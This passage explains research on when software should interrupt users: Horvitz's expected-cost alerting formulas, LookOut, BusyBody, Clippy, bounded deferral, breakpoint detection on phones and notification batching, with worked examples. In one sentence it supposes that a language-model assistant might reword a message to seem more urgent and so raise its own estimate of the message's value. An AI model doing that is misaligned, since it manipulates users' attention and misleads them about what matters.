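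Volunteers rated statements from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). On the quiet day, the average rating for "I felt distracted" fell from 2.6 to 1.9, and "I felt productive" rose from 3.4 to 3.9. But worry about missing notifications changed more, rising from 1.8 to 2.9, and volunteers felt less connected with friends and family. Eight said they had missed something important or urgent. One, whose friend was angry about an unanswered message, spent the rest of the afternoon with the phone in hand.

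Average stress didn't change. Pielot and Rello suggested that some people relaxed without interruptions while others grew anxious about what they might be missing, and that these effects canceled each other out. One volunteer felt "liberated" and another "paranoid". Twelve of the 30 said they had checked their phones more often than usual. The ratings also showed an increase, but it would have been too small to reach the usual threshold for significance if the test had allowed for a change in either direction.

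The volunteers knew they were taking part in a "notification detox" and reported their own productivity, so some of the gain may reflect their expectations. Their later behavior is harder to dismiss. After the experiment, 22 of them planned to turn off some alerts or use a do-not-disturb setting. Two years later, 13 said they had fully done so and another four said they had in part.

Email alerts at work were harder to give up. Iqbal and Horvitz (2010), in *Notifications and Awareness*, recorded how people used their computers over two weeks. According to Pielot and Rello's summary, 20 workers turned their email alerts off for one of those weeks. Most of them then checked their email less often, but some checked it more. Although they knew the alerts disrupted them, all of them turned the alerts back on afterwards because they wanted to know what was coming in.

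Pielot and Rello also describe a larger experiment, in which Kushlev and colleagues asked 221 university students to spend one week with alerts on and their phones within reach, and another with alerts off and their phones out of sight. The students reported more inattention and hyperactivity during the week with alerts. Both are symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), but a rise in symptoms over one week is not a diagnosis. Some of the benefit of the other week may have come from putting the phone away rather than turning off alerts. Other researchers have since tried delivering notifications in batches, which could give people some quiet without leaving them wondering all day what they have missed.

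Harm to attention may build up over months, so even a week-long experiment may miss it. People in these experiments felt different within days when their alerts stopped, but the results don't show whether years of alerts do damage that remains after someone turns them off.

### From experiments to a cost model

In *Models of Attention in Computing and Communication* (2003), Horvitz, Kadie and colleagues proposed using studies of disruption to set the interruption costs in software that decides when to deliver a message. Their system inferred the user's probable state of attention, such as "high-focus solo activity" or "conversation in office". It held a separate cost for each type of alert in each state, and users could change the defaults with sliders.

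Letting the cost of an interruption vary with the user's state fits much of the evidence. A designer could set a higher cost for someone who is skimming a list or has just started a task, and a person who hates interruptions can use the sliders to say so. But the experiments measured seconds per item and points on a stress scale, while the model requires a price. Someone still has to decide how much two and a half points of stress are worth, and two users might reasonably give very different answers.

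Effects that build up are harder to account for. The participants in the 2008 experiment rated their stress once, after a batch of emails with an interruption every two minutes. Dividing the increase in stress by the number of interruptions wouldn't show how much one interruption causes, because a single call in twenty minutes might have caused none. The effect of a tenth message can depend on the nine before it, so the software needs to keep track of what the user has already received that day as well as what they are doing now.

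Going without notifications also has drawbacks, at least for people who are expecting news. Some of Pielot and Rello's volunteers checked their phones about every half hour on the day without notifications. Someone waiting for a landlord's answer may do the same, interrupting their work each time only to find no message.

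## Weighing the value of a message against the cost of interrupting

Silence and interruption both have drawbacks, so a program that delivers messages needs a way to compare them. In *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999) estimated what a user would lose by reading an email later instead of now, subtracted the harm of the alert, and sent the alert if the result was positive.

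### Inferring what the user is doing

How disruptive an alert is depends on what it interrupts, and a computer can't observe that directly. Horvitz and colleagues therefore listed states of attention, including focused writing, listening to a presentation, casual conversation and private time. Their software calculated the probability of each.

It did this with a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which arrows show which variables influence which others, and each variable has a table of probabilities. The time of day, the user's appointments and any approaching deadlines influence the state of attention. That state influences what the computer can detect, such as typing, mouse movements, switches between programs and, through a microphone, signs of conversation in the office. The software uses this evidence to infer which states could have produced it.

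An example with invented numbers shows how software could estimate the probability that a user is focused from their typing. Suppose that on a Tuesday morning a user is focused 40 percent of the time and lightly occupied the rest. They type steadily in 90 percent of their focused moments and 40 percent of the others. They are therefore focused and typing steadily in 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 of all moments, and lightly occupied and typing steadily in 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the software detects steady typing, the probability that the user is focused is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.24) = 0.6.

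Voices in the room or a meeting on the calendar would also change the figure. Horvitz and colleagues also designed a network that links each moment to the one before, because someone who was concentrating a minute ago probably still is.

### From probabilities to a decision

The *expected cost of alerting*, or ECA, is the average cost of an alert over the states the user may be in:

ECA = Σⱼ C(*A*, *F*ⱼ) × p(*F*ⱼ | *E*)

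Here *A* is the type of alert, *F*ⱼ is one of the states of attention, and *E* is the evidence. C(*A*, *F*ⱼ) is the cost of that alert in that state, and Σ means the software adds the results for all the states. If an alert costs the user 50 cents when they are focused and 5 cents when they are lightly occupied, the ECA is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 5, or 32 cents. The cost covers more than lost concentration, so a window that hides the user's work until they close it costs more than one that appears briefly and goes away.

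The value of an alert depends on the message's *criticality*, which is what the user loses by acting on it late. To simplify the calculation, Horvitz and colleagues sorted emails into classes and gave each class a constant rate of loss. Suppose urgent emails lose 8 cents of value a minute and routine ones lose half a cent. An email with a 20 percent chance of being urgent and an 80 percent chance of being routine then has an expected criticality (EC) of 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 2 cents a minute.

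Most people check their email without an alert, so the software also estimates when the user would next do so. The *expected value of transmitting an alert*, or EVTA, is the loss that the alert prevents in the meantime. With a constant rate of loss, their formula simplifies to

EVTA = EC × (*T* − *t*)

where *t* is the present and *T* is the time at which the user would be expected to read the message unprompted. If that is 15 minutes away, the EVTA is 2 × 15, or 30 cents. The *net expected value of an alert* is then

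NEVA = EVTA − ECA

which comes to 30 − 32, or −2 cents. The software holds the alert.

This was a close decision. If the user weren't going to check their inbox for 17 minutes, or if the probability that they were focused were 0.5 instead of 0.6, the NEVA would be positive. Mistakes in such cases don't matter much, because the two options differ by only a few cents. Serious mistakes come from badly wrong estimates, such as setting the cost of an interruption at 5 cents for someone who would pay 50 to avoid it.

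If the user is still focused five minutes later and still due to check at the same time, the EVTA has dropped to 20 cents, so there is even less reason to interrupt. If they stop typing and start browsing, the ECA might drop to 5 cents, and the software would send the alert.

The formula assumes that a message loses value at a constant rate, which is a simplification. An email announcing that a meeting will start in ten minutes loses most of its value when the meeting starts. A user who will check in exactly 15 minutes will miss the start, while one who is equally likely to check in five minutes or in 25 has an even chance of seeing the email in time. The formula gives the same answer in both cases because it uses only the average wait. Horvitz and colleagues recognized that losses could follow a curve and that they usually slow down once the meeting is over.

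In their later Notification Platform, Horvitz and colleagues repeated the calculation for every device and every style of alert, such as a small picture with no sound or a large one with a chime. The software reduced the value of a message if the device could show only part of it or the user might not notice it. It then chose the option with the highest net value. Suppose a silent banner costs the user 6 cents on average and has a 40 percent chance of being noticed. Its net value for the email above is 0.4 × 30 − 6, or 6 cents, so the banner is worth showing even though the louder alert isn't. This calculation provides a rule for choosing a channel at a particular moment, which calm technology lacks.

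### The threshold for offering help

An offer of help is harder to value than an email because its value depends on what the user is trying to do. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) addresses uncertainty about the user's goals in systems where both the person and the program can start things. Its example is LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's email and calendar program. When the user opened an email, LookOut used a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages to estimate the probability that they would want to schedule something. It could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

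There are four possible outcomes, and Horvitz gave each one a utility, a number for how good it is for the user. It is simplest to measure them from the outcome in which the program rightly stays silent:

| | User wants help | User doesn't want help |
|---|---|---|
| Program offers help | Benefit, *B* | False alarm, −C_FP |
| Program stays silent | Miss, −C_FN | 0 |

If *p* is the probability that the user wants help, the expected utility of an offer is *pB* − (1 − *p*)C_FP. The expected utility of silence is −*p*C_FN. The threshold, *p*\*, is the probability at which the two are equal. Setting them equal and solving for *p* gives

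*p*\* = C_FP / (*B* + C_FP + C_FN)

The program should make the offer if *p* is above the threshold and stay silent if it is below.

Suppose the benefit is 10, a miss costs 2 and a false alarm costs 5. The threshold is 5/17, or about 0.29. If the designer thinks a false alarm costs only 1, the threshold falls to 1/13, or about 0.08. The program will then make an offer when there is a 20 percent chance that the user wants it. By the designer's figures, this offer has an expected utility of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1, or 1.2. Its real expected utility is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5, or −2, compared with −0.4 for silence. Four out of five such offers will be unwanted, and the program will keep making them because it calculates a gain.

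The threshold should also change with the situation. It should rise when someone is concentrating deeply, because a false alarm is then more harmful. Horvitz noted that being in a hurry makes a miss more harmful, which lowers the threshold. Someone racing to finish a report is both focused and rushed, so it isn't obvious which way the threshold should move.

LookOut could also ask users whether they wanted help. A question usually annoys people less than an unwanted action does, but it is also less useful than doing what they want. Suppose the earlier values stay the same, and a question is worth 7 if the user wants help and −1 if they don't. The program should then do nothing when *p* is below 0.10, ask when it is between 0.10 and 0.57, and act when it is higher. Without the option of asking, it would do nothing until *p* reached 0.29. Being able to ask a question that causes little annoyance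 therefore makes the program speak more often, even though an assistant's designers may present its requests for approval as a form of restraint.

Horvitz wanted LookOut to behave like a courteous butler. If the user ignored a question, an animated character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. Users could set the four utilities themselves or choose the thresholds directly. In lecture slides from 2026, Mutlu calls the paper the foundational framework for proactive intelligent systems.

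### Putting a price on interruption

Both rules need a figure for the cost of an interruption. The Microsoft researchers asked users how many dollars they would pay to avoid the disruptive part of an alert, a method medical decision analysts had used for decades. But the amount varies with the situation, and people don't want to keep estimating it throughout the day.

The Interruption Workbench, an earlier Microsoft system, recorded people on video as they worked and logged what happened on their computers. The participants then reviewed their recordings and marked how much an interruption would have cost them at different points. The software learned to predict those costs from the log.

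*BusyBody* (Horvitz, Koch and Apacible, 2004) replaced the video with a small pop-up window. Now and then, a harp sounded and the window appeared with two buttons, "Busy" and "Not Busy". BusyBody matched the answers to records of typing, open windows, meetings, location and conversation, and built a model for each user. Users could then set a dollar cost for being interrupted in each state. One user chose one dollar when busy and nothing when free, so a 70 percent chance of being busy meant an expected cost of 70 cents.

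After several weeks, Horvitz and colleagues tested the models for four participants on answers the models hadn't been trained on. The models classified 87 percent of a manager's answers correctly, and 70, 71 and 85 percent of three software developers' answers. The two most accurate models had also learned from the most answers. The results are hard to interpret, though, because the paper doesn't report how often each person was busy. If the manager was busy 85 percent of the time, a program that always guessed "busy" would have done almost as well.

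Kapoor and Horvitz (2008), in *Experience Sampling for Building Predictive User Models*, ran a larger, two-week test with 37 Microsoft employees to compare four ways of choosing when to show the pop-up. The first chose moments at random, and the second chose moments when the model's prediction was least certain. The third weighed what the model would learn against the cost of interrupting the user. The fourth did the same but could also set aside old answers that no longer fitted the user's situation and bring them back later.

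| When the pop-up appeared | Pop-ups per day | Answered "busy" | Accuracy after two weeks | Annoyance, from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 21.4 | 73% | 66% | 7.4 |
| When the model was unsure | 19.7 | 64% | 63% | 6.4 |
| When worth the cost | 16.2 | 63% | 71% | 6.2 |
| When worth the cost, with forgetting | 4.7 | 47% | 70% | 4.9 |

Every participant received about two extra pop-ups an hour at random times, which the researchers used to test the models. These may have added to the annoyance in all four groups.

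The fourth method was the best way to learn because it needed an average of 36 answers in two weeks, compared with 256 for random pop-ups, and was about as accurate as any of the others. Being asked less often also seems to have made people more patient. Of the 11 participants who didn't want the questions limited to a short training period, five had used this method.

The trained model's accuracy was less impressive, at 66 percent. People in the random group answered "busy" 73 percent of the time, so a program that always guessed "busy" would have been right more often. The comparison is a little unfair to the model, because its score includes its first days, when it had little to learn from. A program that always guessed "busy" would also never deliver an alert, but that might have been the better policy under the costs Kapoor and Horvitz assumed, which were $2 for treating a busy person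 as free and $1 for treating a free person as busy. Never delivering an alert would then have cost about 27 cents per decision, while a model that was wrong 34 percent of the time would have cost at least 34 cents.

The prices were the researchers' own assumptions, and a different pair could reverse the result. The result also depends on what "busy" means. Participants were told to choose it only if they wouldn't stop to look at an alert they knew was urgent, yet they chose it nearly three-quarters of the time, which is surprising. Perhaps office workers really are that busy, or perhaps people who have heard a chime many times that day are inclined to press "Busy".

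The ECA formula needs the probability that a user is busy, not just a label. Two models that are both right 70 percent of the time can give very different probabilities. If one gives a 55 percent chance that the user is busy and the other gives 95 percent, both predict "busy." But if interrupting a busy user costs one dollar, the expected costs differ by 40 cents, which is enough to change many decisions about whether to send an alert.

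### Predicting which emails are urgent

The other half of the calculation is the value of the message. In their 1999 paper, Horvitz and colleagues used a family of prototypes called Priorities to estimate how critical emails were. A classifier based its estimate on who had sent an email, whether it had gone to one person or a mailing list, and whether it mentioned a future date. It also used phrases such as "as soon as possible" and "can you", and signs of junk mail, such as "Free!"

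The researchers trained the classifier on about 1,500 messages, roughly half high priority and half low. They tested it on 250 messages of each kind, which a user had picked from a large inbox, and reported that it separated the two effectively. The test was probably easier than real use, because someone who picks examples of urgent and routine email is likely to skip the ambiguous ones.

In a second test, one of the paper's authors rated the urgency of 200 everyday emails that had arrived over three days, on a scale from 1 to 100. The correlation between these ratings and the software's estimates was 0.9, where 1 would mean that the two rose and fell together perfectly. This is a strong result, but it comes from one inbox and one person, who had also helped design the system.

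A high correlation also doesn't show that the estimates are the right number of cents. If the software made every message seem ten times as urgent as it was, the correlation would still be 0.9. The inbox would be in the same order, so someone who used Priorities only to sort email would notice no difference. But every EVTA would be ten times too high, and the software would interrupt its user almost constantly.

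Many people at Microsoft tried a version of Priorities that sorted email by urgency and could play different sounds or forward important messages to a phone. A separate test version, Priorities-Attend, inferred the user's attention and used NEVA to decide on alerts. Horvitz and colleagues wrote that their experience suggested the approach could fundamentally change how people work with email. They didn't report a trial comparing NEVA with ordinary alerts, so there is much less evidence for the complete method than for its individual parts.

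### Lumière and the Office Assistant

Microsoft had an earlier chance to test these ideas on the public. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) described a research system, begun in 1993, that inferred when Excel users needed help. The researchers first had volunteers work on spreadsheet tasks while experts in another room watched a copy of their screens and typed advice. The volunteers believed the advice came from an experimental help system.

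The experts could often work out what someone was trying to do, but they were usually unsure, and bad advice was harmful. Volunteers took it seriously even though they knew the system was experimental, and they tried the features it mentioned. The experts took this as a sign that they had guessed right and gave more of the same advice. With practice, they learned to give less advice and to begin it with phrases like "if you are trying to do x". Any assistant that learns from its users' reactions could make the same mistake, since people may follow a suggestion because it distracted them.

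The Excel prototype looked for signs of trouble, such as a search through several menus followed by a pause. If the probability that the user wanted help passed a threshold, it opened a small window that didn't interrupt typing. The window closed with a short apology if the user ignored it. It also had a slider, which Horvitz calls a "volume control" in *Lumiere Project*, that moved the threshold between "bother me less" and "bother me more".

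Microsoft based the Office Assistant, released in Office 97, on this research. Most people remember it as Clippy, an animated paperclip. It covered far more tasks than the prototype, with up to thousands of possible user goals in each program, but it kept no lasting record of a user's skills and considered only their most recent actions. Microsoft also left out the part that decided when to offer help. According to Horvitz and colleagues, the Bayesian model's results were available only when the user asked for assistance.

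The paperclip still appeared unasked to offer tips, following fairly simple rules set by the Office team. Horvitz recalls that the researchers feared this would distract people. Under the best-known rule, when someone typed "Dear" and a name in a new document and pressed return, the assistant remarked that they seemed to be writing a letter.

Steven Sinofsky, who worked on Office at the time, gives the product team's side in Hardcore Software's *042. Clippy*. He calls the letter prompt "really the mistake" and agrees that deciding when to appear was the hardest part. But he thinks the AI "proved inadequate at the time" because Office had too many commands and too many decisions to make at any moment. He was hurt when the researcher behind the Bayesian work told *The Economist* that the trouble was that Microsoft hadn't used enough of it. Sinofsky writes that Clippy was as much the researchers'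 work as the product team's.

Microsoft never released the version that controlled its own interruptions, so the history can't settle this argument. But the threshold formula helps explain what went wrong with the letter prompt. Someone who types "Dear Anna" is almost certainly writing a letter, so the rule was excellent at identifying the user's activity. But *p* has to be the probability that the user wants help, and most people can write a letter without any. The benefit was also small, because accepting the offer opened what Sinofsky describes as an incredibly complicated series of options. If the benefit is 1, the harm from a false alarm is 5 and a miss does no harm, the program should stay silent unless the probability that the user wants help is at least 5/6, or about 83 percent.

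People could turn the assistant off, and Microsoft retired it two releases later. *Intelligent Failures* (Baym, Shifman and colleagues, 2019) describes it as "often hated" while it was in the product.

### What the formulas take for granted

The formulas assume that the value of a message comes from outside the system. *Decision theoretic principles and policies for notification*, a Microsoft patent by Horvitz, Hovel and Kadie, separates the sources of messages from the program that decides whether to deliver them, although a source can attach its own priority. A sender who knew how Priorities worked could have added "right away" to every request to make it seem more urgent. A language-model assistant can raise its own estimate of a message's value in the same way. If it replaces "New listing" with "Someone else may take this apartment today", the estimate may rise even though the assistant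 has learned nothing new about the apartment.

They also treat costs and benefits as separate quantities, so that the software can subtract one from the other. The ECA depends on the type of alert and the user's state, and Horvitz and colleagues let it rise when an alert contained more information. It doesn't depend on how tempting the message is, although that made a difference in Fournier's experiment. Sometimes an alert is most useful when the cost of interrupting is highest. For example, an accountant who is concentrating hard on adding up the wrong column would want to be told immediately.

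Another simplification is to judge each message separately. When Horvitz and colleagues combined several emails into one alert, they added up the values of the individual messages, and they warned that this could count the same information twice if the emails were about the same thing. Earlier alerts can also make later ones more costly. Suppose an assistant has 20 messages to send in a day, each with an EVTA of 35 cents and an ECA of 32 cents. Judged separately, all 20 are worth sending, for a total gain of 60 cents. But if each alert makes the next one a cent more costly, the last costs 51 cents and the total cost is $8.30, while the benefits are only $7. The user is $1.30 worse off, and the assistant should have stopped after the third or fourth message.

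Finally, the formulas rely on preferences staying the same, at least until the user changes a setting. The forgetting method in Kapoor and Horvitz's experiment could adapt when someone moved from the office to their kitchen table, but its prices were fixed. The alerts themselves may change how much people would pay to avoid them. After a month of daily suggestions, one person may have become good at ignoring them, and another may have stopped expecting a quiet morning. Either might now pay less to avoid the next alert, so software that asked them for a new price would interrupt them more.

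## Waiting for a better moment

In the earlier example, the software held an email because alerting a focused user would have cost 2 cents more than it gained. But the alert may be worth sending a minute later, once the user is no longer focused. Achlioptas and Horvitz (2005), in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, studied a policy called *bounded deferral*, in which software holds an alert while the user is busy and delivers it when the user is free or a maximum wait runs out, whichever comes first.

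The maximum wait also reassures the user. Someone who knows that no alert will wait more than four minutes has less reason to keep checking their inbox than someone who has turned alerts off.

### Choosing the maximum wait

The best maximum depends on the user and the message. Let *c* be the cost of interrupting a busy user, f(t) the value that a message has lost *t* seconds after it arrived, and g(t) the probability that the user is still busy by then. Achlioptas and Horvitz assume, for simplicity, that interrupting a free user costs nothing. If the software waits for at most *t* seconds, the expected cost is

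W(t) = (c + f(t)) g(t) + ∫₀ᵗ −g′(s) f(s) ds

The term before the integral covers the case in which the user is still busy when the waiting time *t* runs out, which has probability g(t). The user then bears both the interruption cost and the loss from the whole delay. The integral covers the cases in which the user becomes free at some earlier moment *s* and bears only the loss up to then, f(s). The probability of becoming free in a tiny interval around *s* is −g′(s) ds, with a minus sign because g falls over time. The integral multiplies each loss by this probability and adds up the results for all moments before *t*.

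The derivative of W gives the effect of waiting slightly longer:

W′(t) = f′(t) g(t) + c g′(t)

Waiting longer adds to the loss from delay if the user is still busy, but it also lowers the chance of having to interrupt them. The best policy is to send the message at once, to wait until the user is free however long that takes, or to set a maximum at a point where W stops falling and starts to rise. At such a point W′ = 0 and W″ > 0. (The paper's general condition has W″ < 0, which would pick out the worst waiting time nearby instead of the best. The sign is right in its special case.)

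That special case is g(t) = exp(−λt), which means that a busy user has the same chance of becoming free in every second, no matter how long they have been busy. The average time until they are free is then 1/λ seconds, and waiting pays as long as

f′(t) < λc

Suppose busy spells last 43 seconds on average and an interruption costs 43 cents. Each second of waiting then has a 1 in 43 chance of saving 43 cents, so it saves 1 cent on average. The software should keep waiting while the message loses less than 1 cent of value a second.

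Three invented messages show how delay can reduce a message's value to one busy user. News of a television discount loses a tenth of a cent in value each second. A message that a colleague can't find a file while presenting to a client loses 2 cents a second. A landlord's offer of apartment viewings loses nothing for the first minute, then 3 cents a second for half a minute while other people book the places, and nothing after that because none are left.

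| Message | Expected cost if sent now | Wait at most 60 seconds | Wait until the user is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television discount | 43 cents | 14 cents | 4 cents |
| Missing file | 43 cents | 75 cents | 86 cents |
| Apartment viewings | 43 cents | 11 cents | 16 cents |

The discount should wait until the user is free, and the colleague's message should go at once. Neither needs a maximum wait, because the loss per second and the chance of the user becoming free do not change over time. If waiting is worthwhile at first, it remains worthwhile until the user is free.

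The viewings do need one. The user has a 75 percent chance of becoming free within the minute, in which case they lose nothing. If they are still busy after 60 seconds, the software interrupts them just before the places start to go. Achlioptas and Horvitz analyze losses of this shape, which grow slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. The rate of loss can rise above λc only once, and that moment is the only maximum worth considering. The software still has to compare it with waiting until the user is free. If the viewings had been worth only 30 cents, for example, the software should never have interrupted, because the interruption costs 43 cents.

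### How long people stay busy

Bounded deferral works best when busy spells are short. Achlioptas and Horvitz analyzed records of 113 Microsoft employees, including managers, developers, software testers and administrators, over three working days. The software logged 4,803 busy spells between 10 a.m. and 4 p.m., while people were active at their computers. The spells averaged 43.12 seconds, with a standard deviation of 51.79 seconds, and most ended within a minute or two.

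These figures are based on rules the employees had written for a system that routed their phone calls, so they don't measure attention. The rules defined "busy" by which application an employee was using and whether a microphone detected conversation. If someone's rule counted the word processor as busy and the browser as free, they counted as free whenever they looked something up, even in the middle of writing a paragraph.

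The total busy time recorded also seems low, at about 14 spells totalling ten minutes per person per day. In Kapoor and Horvitz's later experiment, employees who received pop-ups at random times answered "busy" 73 percent of the time. If people really concentrate for 20 minutes at a stretch, with brief visits to other windows, the break-even loss falls from 1 cent a second to about 2 cents a minute. The television discount, which loses 6 cents a minute, would then be worth sending at once.

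The average wait also depends on how much the busy spells vary in length. In the exponential model the standard deviation equals the mean, but here it was larger. A message is more likely to arrive during a long spell than a short one, because long spells take up more of the day. For messages that arrive at random, the average wait is the sum of the squared mean and the squared standard deviation, divided by twice the mean, or about 53 seconds. Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani, in *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*, describe the lengths of the busy spells as an upper bound on how long messages would have to wait. No message waits longer than the spell it arrives in, but the average wait can be longer than the average spell.

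Someone who has been busy for five minutes is probably in one of the long spells, so they are less likely to become free in the next second than someone who has just become busy. The break-even loss therefore falls as the wait goes on, and the assistant may reach a point where it should stop holding a message, even one that loses value at a steady rate. Achlioptas and Horvitz were working on policies that took this into account.

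People also differ greatly in how long they stay hard to interrupt. In the Interruption Workbench recordings, the periods when an interruption would have been most costly averaged 21 seconds for a program manager and 202 seconds for a software developer. If each interruption cost 43 cents, a message that loses half a cent of value each second should wait for the manager but go to the developer at once, because the developer would take so long to become free. The formula therefore gives less protection to people who concentrate for longer, unless the software also sets a higher cost for interrupting them, which for the developer and this message would have to be more than about a dollar.

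Horvitz and colleagues also estimated how delaying email alerts would affect two employees. They matched the arrival times of a working week's email with each person's busy spells. If the software had alerted them to every email immediately, one would have received 20 alerts while busy and the other 80. With a maximum wait of four minutes, the first would have received four and the second none. These figures were calculated from records, and neither employee actually worked with delayed alerts, so the study doesn't show whether the delays would have helped them work better.

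### The gap between two tasks

Software can also wait for a task boundary, when the user has just finished one part of a job and not yet started the next. Bailey and Iqbal (2008), in *Understanding changes in mental workload during execution of goal-directed tasks*, explain that notifications may be less disruptive when mental workload is low, and that theorists expected workload to drop between subtasks. For example, an accountant who has just written down a total has much less to keep in mind than one who is halfway down the column.

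The gap can be short, and a message that arrives a few seconds late may reach the user just after they have begun to memorize something new. In the book-title experiment, messages were most likely to make people forget their target at that point.

Experiments support holding notifications until a person is between tasks. *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues, 2019) describes a laboratory study by Adamczyk and Bailey in which notifications arrived at random during tasks such as editing text. Participants felt more time pressure, effort and frustration than people who worked without interruptions. When notifications came only between tasks, participants avoided these effects.

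The experimenters in that laboratory knew where one task ended and another began, but an assistant has to work it out. In *Understanding and Developing Models for Detecting and Differentiating Breakpoints during Interactive Tasks*, Iqbal and Bailey tried to detect these boundaries without identifying the task. They recorded people's ordinary computer work, had observers review the recordings, and looked for boundaries of three sizes. In writing, for example, these might be the end of a sentence, a section and a whole report.

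Iqbal and Bailey (2007), in *Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling*, then tested such models on new sequences of tasks. The models found boundaries reasonably well but were worse than expected at telling their sizes apart. In a second study, people were less frustrated and reacted faster when notifications were scheduled at boundaries than when they were delivered immediately.

Confusing small boundaries with large ones matters because interruptions cost less at large boundaries, but large boundaries are rarer. Suppose an interruption costs 43 cents in mid-sentence, 28 cents at a small boundary 30 seconds away, and 3 cents at a large one 20 minutes away. A message that loses a tenth of a cent of value each second should go at the small boundary, where the total cost is 31 cents, because waiting for the large one would raise it to $1.23. A message that loses a hundredth of a cent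 each second should wait for the large boundary, where the total is 15 cents. If the software mistakes the small boundary for the large one, the slower-losing message will cost about 28 cents.

The deferral formula also needs a small change here, because interrupting a user at a boundary still does some harm, *b*. Waiting therefore avoids only *c* − *b*, and the break-even loss becomes λ(*c* − *b*), where 1/λ is now the average time to the next boundary. An assistant that underestimates *b* will wait too long for a boundary.

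### Breakpoints on phones

Phones give fewer clues than a word processor about what their owner is doing, but they have motion sensors, and researchers can test them on far more people. Okoshi, Tsubouchi and colleagues (2017), in *Attention and Engagement-Awareness in the Wild*, added a detector of breakpoints, another name for task boundaries, to Yahoo! JAPAN's Android app, which sends news notifications. For three weeks, they compared notifications held until a breakpoint with ones delivered immediately, across more than 680,000 users.

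With the detector, response time was 49.7 percent shorter. Users also opened more notifications, but the increase was modest, at most about 5.5 percent, according to a press release from Yahoo! JAPAN (2017).

In *People's Interruptibility in-the-wild*, Tsubouchi and Okoshi (2017) report that the detector delayed notifications by about four minutes on average. The 49.7 percent figure covers only responses to notifications that had already arrived, so it excludes this delay. But they also report that in most cases the delay didn't make people open notifications later overall, and even led them to open them earlier. A headline that arrives while someone's phone is in a coat pocket goes unread until they take the phone out.

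The app checked for a breakpoint whenever a sensor reading or setting changed. It used a linear model that added up the weights of the features present at that moment. The model had 387 features, such as the hour, the volume, the type of network and whether the phone was moving. Many described a change of state, such as from still to tilting. The researchers trained the first version on 39 phones over 35 days. During the main study, they retrained it every night on users' data and sent the new version to every phone.

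Tsubouchi and Okoshi labeled a detected breakpoint "true" if the user opened the notification within ten seconds. In several of these, a phone that had been still began to tilt, probably often because someone had picked it up. The model also gave more weight to turning the volume up than to turning it down. Tsubouchi and Okoshi thought this made sense, because people often turn the sound down when they start work or something else that needs concentration.

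A quick response doesn't show that an interruption did little harm, though. Someone who picks up a phone to send an address to a waiting friend may tap a headline within two seconds and forget about the friend. This would count as a success, because the model was trained to predict when people were likely to open the news. The researchers didn't report whether it also chose moments when reading the news did least harm to whatever else people were doing. In its release, Yahoo! JAPAN described the aim as predicting when users were likely to open notifications, and left whether they enjoyed the content to later research.

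In *Real-World Product Deployment of Adaptive Push Notification Scheduling on Smartphones*, Okoshi, Tsubouchi and Tokuda (2019) tested a redesigned system on 382,518 users for 28 days and found that the click rate rose by up to 60.7 percent. Yahoo! JAPAN then turned the system on for everyone who used its Android app, more than 10 million people.

The moment someone picks up a phone may not be the best time to send a notification, even for the sender's purposes. *Not So Timely* (2025) used data from a large Chinese notification platform to study messages that arrived just as people turned on their screens. These messages reduced daily use of the app that sent them, while messages that arrived one or two minutes later produced significantly more engagement. The study suggests that immediate messages may feel intrusive. Possibly, too, people turn on their phones to do something specific, and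 after a minute or two many have finished and reached a boundary between tasks.

### Putting messages together

An assistant can also wait so that several messages share one interruption. Suppose two emails like the one at the start of this section are worth 30 cents each and would cost 32 cents each to announce separately. Neither justifies its own alert. Together they are worth 60 cents, and a joint alert might cost only 36, because the user has to leave their work and find their place again only once. The software should send the joint alert, for a net gain of 24 cents.

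This works only if the second email comes soon enough. Each email is worth 2 cents for every minute left before the user would check the inbox anyway. If the second arrives six minutes after the first, nine of the original 15 minutes remain, so each email is worth 18 cents. Together they are worth 36 cents, which is exactly what the joint alert costs. If the second email arrives any later, the alert costs more than the two emails are worth.

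Delivering messages in *batches* at fixed times is simpler, because the software doesn't have to estimate anyone's attention. Fitz and colleagues tested this on 237 smartphone owners in India, most of them employed, with an average age of 30. Participants received notifications as usual for a week. For the next two weeks, an Android app delivered them as usual, every hour, three times a day or never, depending on each person's randomly assigned group. The three daily batches came at 9 a.m., 3 p.m. and 9 p.m. Everyone could still open an app to check for messages at any time.

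Participants answered questions each evening on a scale from 1 to 7, and the app counted how often they unlocked their phones.

| Average | As usual | Hourly | Three times a day | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt interrupted by notifications | 2.86 | 2.39 | 2.32 | 2.07 |
| Found it easy to concentrate | 4.55 | 4.86 | 5.18 | 4.83 |
| Felt stressed | 2.81 | 2.64 | 2.42 | 2.94 |
| Felt they were missing important notifications | 2.74 | 3.23 | 3.62 | 3.47 |
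| Felt anxious | 2.68 | 2.75 | 2.89 | 3.17 |
| Phone unlocks | 57 | 50 | 37 | 46 |

Delivering notifications in three batches a day worked best. People in this group concentrated better, felt less stressed and more productive, and unlocked their phones about a third less often than people who received notifications as usual. (One sentence in the paper gives "greater stress" for this group, but the abstract and figures show less.) Hourly batches made people feel less interrupted but had no other reliable effect. An hour may be too short for people to stop thinking about their phones, or the benefits may have been too small to detect in groups of this size.

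People without notifications felt the least interrupted, but they were more anxious than people with ordinary notifications and didn't concentrate reliably better. Fitz and colleagues attribute the anxiety to fear of missing out. This can't be the whole explanation, because people with three batches a day were at least as likely to feel they were missing important notifications, yet their anxiety rose much less. Perhaps knowing that everything would arrive by nine in the evening helped them.

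The group without notifications also responded differently from the university students described earlier, who reported less inattention during a week with their alerts off. Fitz and colleagues point out that the students could turn their alerts back on whenever they wanted, while participants couldn't change the Android app's settings. A quiet period that people control may therefore be easier to live with than one a program imposes.

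The evidence for the benefits of batching has limits. Fitz and colleagues compared the groups on more than 20 measures without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some differences may be due to chance. The groups reported feeling about equally distracted. The researchers also excluded 108 people who had answered too few of the daily surveys, although people dropped out at similar rates whether or not the app changed their notifications. The two-week study was too short to show whether the benefits last, or whether friends and colleagues would get used to slower replies.

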